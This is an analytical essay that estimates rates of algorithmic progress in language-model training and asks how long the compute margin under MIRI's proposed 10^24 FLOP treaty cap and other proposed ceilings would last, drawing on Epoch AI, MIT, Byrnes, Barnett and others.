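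Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. He compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, from 2025. He considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen3 is vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he can tell, from large AI laboratories.

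Millidge writes from experience in the field and admits he has no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better. He proposed settling the matter by training old and new architectures on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* is close to that test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team chose one published training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public collection of text. The collections run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a classifier to predict which text would improve a model. The team trained models using combinations of these recipes and collections, with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

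At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and replacing the recipe cut it 3.7-fold, so data accounts for about two thirds of the separate gains on a logarithmic scale. These gains multiply to 44-fold, but the newest recipe on the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, so the gains overlap or the measurements are noisy. The joint gain is 1.57-fold a year, or tenfold in 5.1 years. Counting only the recipes gives 10.7 years, roughly twice as long.

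The team doubts that the split would be the same at larger scales. Small models have little capacity, so careful filtering helps them a lot, whereas large models can absorb mediocre text and need far more text overall. Many changes to the recipes were meant to keep large runs stable, which brings no gain in small ones. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks barely cover those subjects.

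Better data also poorly explains the eight-month halving time. Epoch AI measured perplexity on a fixed text, and better data helps with that only slightly, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho has a related doubt, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. In the Rosetta Stone study, including distilled models hardly changed the rate. But better data remains the easier explanation for the recent gains that came without much growth in training compute.

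Gains from data reduce a compute margin just as other gains do, but they may be limited to the tasks the data covers. Millidge expects Llama 2 to beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, because nobody prepared Qwen3 for them. Developers spend heavily on programming data, so the compute needed to train a model that writes cyberattacks has probably fallen about as fast as the benchmark rates suggest. For a dangerous skill that nobody collects data on, those rates overstate how fast the compute requirement has fallen, at least until someone starts collecting that data.

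### The scale, the test and the years

Scale makes one of the largest differences to the estimates, as the two rows for retrained designs show. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises the MIT results as algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At those rates, tenfold progress takes 5.7 and 2.5 years respectively. In the revised version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gain from algorithmic progress, measured logarithmically, to changes whose benefit grows with compute.

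The choice of benchmark can also matter. After adjusting for cheaper chips, the MIT price study finds that a tenfold fall in price takes 1.8 years on science questions and 1.1 on competition mathematics. An index of many benchmarks averages out such differences, but it doesn't correct for developers preparing models for tests in general. The Rosetta Stone study checked for this and found that scores may be inflated by the equivalent of about one doubling of compute. If that built up over two years, the true rate of algorithmic progress would be 4.2 times a year instead of 6, and a tenfold compute margin would equal 1.6 years of progress instead of 1.3.

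The effect of the years covered is harder to judge. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the 2020 figure of 1.68-fold a year for image classifiers and guessed that progress had since risen to about fourfold a year. That would cut the time for a tenfold gain from 4.4 years to 1.7. Ho also thinks progress may have sped up. But the pre-training study stops in 2023, the year the Intelligence Index data start, so the drop from 2.2 years to ten months between them could come from faster progress, the change of test or both.

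### Short series and guessed compute

Several of the fastest rates come from a few models released within months of each other, and over such short periods small errors in training compute change the estimated rate a great deal. Suppose methods improve tenfold a year, so that a tenfold compute margin buys one year of progress, and the compute estimate for one of two models is wrong by a factor of three. If the models were released a year apart, the margin would appear to buy 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the direction of the error. If they were released five years apart, it would appear to buy 0.9 or 1.1 years.

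Recent data have both weaknesses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain and asks AI companies to publish the true figures. Until they do, the results will keep changing with the choice of method, as with Scher's two averages (0.83 and 0.57 years) and the three Llama families in the Rosetta Stone study (0.8 to 1.7 years).

The selection bias that Whitfill describes is the objection that changes an estimate most. His first-pass correction would raise the pre-training figure from about two years to about 20, and collecting more data of the same kind would not remove the bias.

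### Three sources that agree on about two years

Three well-known estimates nevertheless roughly agree. Epoch AI's pre-training study implies that a tenfold margin equals 2.2 years of progress. The MIT price study's rate of threefold a year implies 2.1 years, and Amodei's rate of fourfold a year implies 1.7. Byrnes argues that the three figures measure different things, so their agreement means little. He says that he wrote his post quickly and has never trained a language model himself.

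Based on the MIT retraining study, Byrnes thinks the first figure is mostly an artefact of scale, because the transformer's advantage grew as training runs got larger. One reader objected that the dataset includes models of many sizes released at various dates after 2018, so the fit could in principle separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, but conceded that the two rose together so closely that the results are very noisy. Byrnes replied that he meant only to warn that Epoch AI's result is easy to misread, not to accuse it of a mistake.

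Byrnes is more puzzled by Amodei's figure. He reads it as a claim that language models became at least 3,000 times as efficient over seven years, which he finds unbelievable, and he suspects double-counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that it can use falls from 60 to 40 per cent because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Its engineers then restore the share to 60 per cent. If the company counts that as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips' full capacity as added compute, it counts part of the same improvement twice. Such work doesn't reduce the number of operations needed for training, so it would not reduce a margin measured in FLOP.

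Some readers thought Amodei meant only that the current rate of progress is fourfold a year. If the annual rate had risen steadily from 1.68-fold to fourfold over seven years, the total would be about 800-fold, far below 3,000-fold. Byrnes calls such readings too charitable, but Amodei did describe the fourfold rate as current and said that progress had probably sped up. His figure is a guess, and it doesn't separate savings in operations from better use of the hardware.

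Byrnes accepts the price study's threefold rate as a measure of how fast models become cheaper to run. He attributes it mainly to distillation, in which small models learn from the largest ones and improve as those improve. One reader argued that distillation should help only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes answered with an example in which a better teacher lets a student with 40 billion parameters match an earlier student with 100 billion. Successive better teachers would lower the price of a given score year after year, even if each took more compute to train.

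His own estimate is much slower. Apart from the transformer and the correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, he thinks better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. That is about 30 per cent a year, at which a tenfold gain takes almost nine years. To check this, he divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 into four parts:

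| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Saves training operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Yes |
| Fitting the software to the chips | 2.5× | Mostly no |
| Better data | 8× | Yes |

The two parts that save operations multiply to a 40-fold saving in seven years, or tenfold every 4.4 years. Better algorithms alone would take ten years to give a tenfold saving. He guessed the split to fit the total, so it can't confirm his account. But here too, leaving out data more than doubles the number of years per tenfold gain.

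The main objection to Byrnes's slow estimate is that it relies on the few techniques the MIT team tested. After a reader listed many newer ones from DeepSeek and from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Byrnes raised his guess from between three- and fivefold to tenfold. A co-author of the MIT study added that it covers only 2012 to mid-2023 and so leaves out important later techniques. Byrnes's estimate of 30 per cent a year is therefore weak evidence about current progress. His criticism of the agreement among the three sources is stronger, because it requires only that they count different things.

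### Two attempts at a single figure

Ho's best guess of tenfold a year (range 2 to 50), or 1.0 year per tenfold margin in compute (0.6 to 3.3), covers post-training as well as pre-training. It is his own judgement after reviewing the published estimates, and he suggests it could easily change.

Tadepalli's figure is a weighted average of four estimates, in log points. At a rate of g log points a year, the requirement falls by a factor of e^g each year (e here is the constant 2.718), so a tenfold fall takes 2.303 / g years.

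| Estimate | Weight | Log points per year | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted price of a GPQA Diamond score, open models | 1/2 | 1.17 | 2.0 |
| Language-model pre-training | 1/6 | 0.99 | 2.3 |
| Image classifiers, fitted curve | 1/6 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Scale-independent gains in the MIT retraining study | 1/6 | 0.09 | 26 |
| Weighted average | | 0.92 (0.42–2.02) | 2.5 (1.1–5.5) |

He weights the estimates this way because his model of automated research depends on how efficiently chips run finished models, which the price estimate comes closest to measuring. He includes the other three because the price data cover only a few open models over a short period. For a cap on training compute, the order of relevance is reversed, and the price estimate is the least relevant.

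Tadepalli's interval is narrower than the spread of his sources' estimates because he averages the widths of their individual intervals, which ignores how far apart the central estimates are. The slowest estimate, 0.09, lies far below the bottom of his pooled range. That estimate had no interval of its own, so he gave it one with the same relative width as the pre-training estimate's interval.

To apply Tadepalli's evidence to a training cap, one could drop his price estimate, which concerns running models, and his scale-independent estimate, which leaves out most of the measured gain. The remaining two average 0.96 log points a year, or 2.4 years per tenfold, almost the same as before. Adding Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain a year from post-training raises the total to 2.05 log points a year and shortens the time to 1.1 years per tenfold, close to Ho's figure. Post-training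 could therefore explain most of the gap between Ho's figure and Tadepalli's, because Ho tries to include it in full and Tadepalli's training estimates leave it out.

That explanation depends on a number for which Anthropic gave no reasoning, and the time-horizon estimate, which includes post-training, is only 1.8 years. Tadepalli uses it elsewhere in the same paper to work out how much of the growth in time horizons comes from better methods. The estimates also differ because they cover different years. Tadepalli's training estimates all stop by 2023, while Ho also considers the benchmark studies of later models, which have the fastest rates and the least certain compute figures.

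Tadepalli's central estimate of 2.5 years is well inside Ho's interval, and Ho's of 1.0 year is just below the bottom of Tadepalli's, so the two disagree less than their central figures suggest. Ho asks the right question for a treaty that limits training compute, but his answer depends more on judgement than Tadepalli's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold algorithmic progress a year, or 1.3 to 3.3 years per tenfold, which includes Tadepalli's figure but not Ho's.

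## What the margin under a proposed 10^24 FLOP cap is worth

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They set the cap that low partly to leave a buffer for algorithmic progress. Nobody knows where danger begins, so the size of the buffer is unknown. If danger began at 10^26 FLOP with 2025 methods, an assumption made only for this calculation, the buffer would be a hundredfold margin. It would last between 1.1 and 4.2 years at the rates researchers have measured, and longer if the treaty slowed research.

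### The draft and its reasons

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from the United States and China must approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model made before the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

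Scher and colleagues set the compute limit below the level at which they would expect danger with current algorithms. The limit is also slightly below the compute developers used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They call their numbers best guesses that need more study.

The limits also fit the hardware rules, which would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At half their top speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Owners of small clusters could therefore exceed the lower limit, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

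The separate limit for older models exists because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A treaty can't stop people from using the ones whose weights are public, but it can try to stop large modifications.

For these models, the margin starts from their own training compute. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP before the agreement is only a factor of ten away. Some of the post-training techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed use 0.1 per cent of the original training compute or less, which for this model is at most 10^22 FLOP, too little to need approval. A new technique that used as little compute and improved the model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would bring it to the danger point without breaking any compute limit.

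### Other proposed ceilings

The July 2026 taxonomy *How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits in four proposals. Two of the proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, though the taxonomy lists a ban at that level.

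| Proposal | Ban above | Licensing or monitoring above | Margin if danger begins at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 100-fold |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not specified | 10-fold |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | None |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | None |

On this assumption, the two proposals with a ban at 10^27 FLOP would have to rely on licensing to stop dangerous runs. Both also limit processing speed. *A Narrow Path* sets its limit at 10^19 FLOP per second, at which a run would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A one-year run would reach only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so in practice the speed limit is tighter than the ban. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher and would allow a run of 10^27 FLOP in under four months.

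### The margin in years

The table uses three yearly rates of algorithmic progress: threefold, from the pre-training study; tenfold, the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter essay; and 60-fold, from the title of MIRI's analysis of recent models. DeepSeek-V3 used three times the compute that the draft would allow, or 0.48 orders of magnitude more, so if algorithms improve tenfold a year, developers could match its performance within the cap after 0.48 years.

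| Years until | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's performance fits under a 10^24 cap | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| A 10^24 cap fails, if danger began at 10^26 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| A 10^25 cap fails, if danger began at 10^26 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.56 |

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Even at the slowest rate, developers could have matched it with 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2025, weeks after MIRI published the draft, so the cap would not keep new models below that level. Scher and colleagues expect this, writing that models trained at the threshold will be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. In both of their central forecasts, Scher and Shah estimate that matching the score of a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, will take well under 10^24 FLOP by September 2026.

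The second and third rows start from the methods of mid-2025, so part of each margin is already gone. By October 2026, the hundredfold margin would have shrunk to about 25-fold at the slowest rate and to between five- and sixfold at the tenfold-a-year rate. At 60-fold a year, it would have run out in August. A cap of 10^25 would have a 2.5-fold margin left at the slowest rate and would already have failed at the two faster rates.

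These results depend heavily on the assumed danger point. If danger began at 10^25 FLOP, the 10^24 cap would last only as long as the table gives for the 10^25 cap. If it began at 10^27, the 10^24 cap would last 6.3, 3.0 or 1.7 years. A single gain as large as the one from reasoning training would also cut the margin by a factor of ten.

### Which rate applies under a cap

A catch-up rate is right for DeepSeek-V3, because others can already learn from the model. The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models, and a developer could train a smaller model on those models' outputs. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, which doesn't clearly include the compute used to generate the outputs. The treaty's technical body could keep distillation off the list of permitted techniques, but that list applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP.

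Even so, 0.27 years is probably too short. The 60-fold rate partly reflects efficient developers catching up with inefficient ones, and DeepSeek was already efficient.

Distillation does less to help small models reach a danger point that no model has reached yet. The measured catch-up rates come from years in which each new generation of large models gave small ones better teachers. A cap would stop better teachers from arriving, so gains from distillation should slow once developers have distilled what they can from the existing models. The gains wouldn't stop immediately, because the largest existing models were probably trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and are strong teachers.

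How long the margin lasts also depends on how the gains from new methods vary with scale. The hundredfold margin is gone when a 10^24 FLOP run with new methods matches a 10^26 FLOP run with 2025 methods, so the new methods must provide a hundredfold gain at 10^24 FLOP. In the MIT retraining study, the transformer's advantage grew roughly as the 0.4 power of compute. If a new method behaved the same way, a hundredfold gain at 10^26 FLOP would be only about a 16-fold gain at 10^24 FLOP, leaving roughly a sixfold margin. This is only an illustration, because the 0.4 power comes from much smaller runs.

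Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes from the same study that, without growing compute, past progress in pre-training would have looked much slower. But researchers working under a cap would look for methods that help at the capped scale. The past record comes from years when developers wanted methods that worked in ever larger runs, so it may understate what researchers under a cap would find.

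For the danger-point calculation, 60-fold a year seems too fast as a central estimate because it includes distillation and differences between developers, and threefold seems too slow because it leaves out post-training. At a rate between three- and tenfold, algorithmic progress would use up the margin under the 10^24 cap in two to four years if research continued as before, but the draft is designed to prevent research from continuing that way.

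### How much compute research needs

A cap could slow research by itself if new methods came from experiments too large to run under it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including some from earlier versions of these models. For each one, he added up the compute for all the models trained in the original paper and noted how fast the hardware was. He then counted how many would have been possible under caps of different sizes.

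Most of the 36 innovations took little compute. The experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations took a negligible amount, mostly because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can test without training a whole model. Barnett concludes that limiting researchers to GPT-2's training compute, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

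His appendix gives a figure for each innovation, so the same count can be made for the thresholds in the MIRI draft.

| Limit on a paper's total compute | Innovations that fit |
|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 |

A ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would not have blocked the published experiments behind any of the 36 methods. The one that used the most compute, which trains models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft's limits are also looser than the table suggests, because they apply to each training run, while the table's figures add up all the runs in a paper.

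The hardware rules would have affected more of the innovations. Of the 23 with a recorded hardware speed, 15 used no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. The other eight, nearly all of which were ways to spread training over many chips, would have needed a monitored facility.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much compute researchers used. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Barnett also weights every innovation equally, and his list omits post-training techniques and anything from companies that keep their methods secret.

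The compute used to develop new innovations is also growing. Excluding innovations that took negligible amounts, it rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that trend continued, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might then slow progress. This concern applies to a cap on a researcher's total compute, though. The draft's limit would still allow a 10^24 FLOP project made up of many smaller runs.

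*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives compute a larger role. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. Since horizon growth depends on the sum of compute growth and algorithmic progress, algorithmic progress must also halve. It would slow from the paper's estimate of 3.5-fold a year to about 1.9-fold, and a hundredfold margin would last 7.4 years instead of 3.7.

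However, the model also implies that algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing, which is hard to believe when so many past innovations came from small experiments. The draft also wouldn't necessarily stop compute from growing, because it limits single runs and allows the production of tracked chips to continue, although the parties could limit yearly output.

### What research restrictions would have to achieve

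The draft therefore directly restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into training spread across unmonitored sites and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues include algorithms because steady progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and because a sudden jump like the transformer could come with little warning.

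The table shows how long the hundredfold margin would last if the restrictions removed half or three quarters of progress, measured logarithmically.

| Share of progress that continues | 3× a year before | 10× a year before | 60× a year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| Half | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |
| A quarter | 16.8 years | 8.0 years | 4.5 years |

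Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. For a hundredfold margin to last 20 years with a fixed cap, efficiency could improve by at most 26 per cent a year. The restrictions would have to stop about four fifths of progress if efficiency would otherwise triple each year, and nine tenths if it would otherwise grow tenfold.

Scher and colleagues believe enforcement is feasible because so few people do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. The draft proposes interviews, employment checks and protection for whistleblowers.

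Much of the early gain in the NanoGPT speedrun came from applying methods that were already public, and a ban on new research would not remove such methods. The list of approved techniques could keep many of them out of runs above 10^22 FLOP, if the inspectors can recognise them. If AI systems can do the research, rules aimed at human researchers become much less effective, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window*.

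### Lowering the threshold

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that governments must lower the threshold as methods improve, but he expects they would also need research restrictions to restrain AI for more than "a few months". That seems too pessimistic for a cap set a hundredfold below the danger point, since that margin would last over a year even if algorithms improved 60-fold a year. His estimate is about right at the two faster rates if the margin is only twofold or threefold.

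Small unmonitored clusters, which also worry Barnett, limit what a lower threshold can achieve. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If danger began at 10^26 FLOP, such a cluster could train a dangerous model in a year once the compute needed had fallen 200-fold. That would take 4.8 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, 2.3 years at tenfold and 1.3 years at 60-fold. A fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would fail only two to eight months earlier, the time the compute needed takes to halve at those rates.

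From then on, lowering the threshold further would make more runs illegal without making them easier to detect, so the parties would also have to shrink the permitted clusters. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible lower limit, which would add one more halving time, but they expect even the limit of 16 to be hard to enforce.

Hidden clusters could become a problem sooner. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites and other methods can find most unconcealed facilities with about 10,000 H100s, and that detection gets much harder below that size. At half speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months. If the compute needed fell tenfold, 1,000 H100s could finish in the same time. The detection threshold comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

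The parties would also need evidence to decide when to lower the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a broad set of abilities and lowering the threshold when one reaches a given level with less compute than before. They would add a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. The MIRI draft also provides for testing models trained within its limits. The head of its technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need the approval of both the United States and China.

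Such tests measure progress only after someone has trained the model. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and he points out that nobody can yet prove to other states that every copy of a model is gone. If the test that justifies a lower cap is also the first to reveal a dangerous model, the lower cap comes too late to prevent that model. The parties would therefore have to lower the cap while the models trained under it still appear safe.
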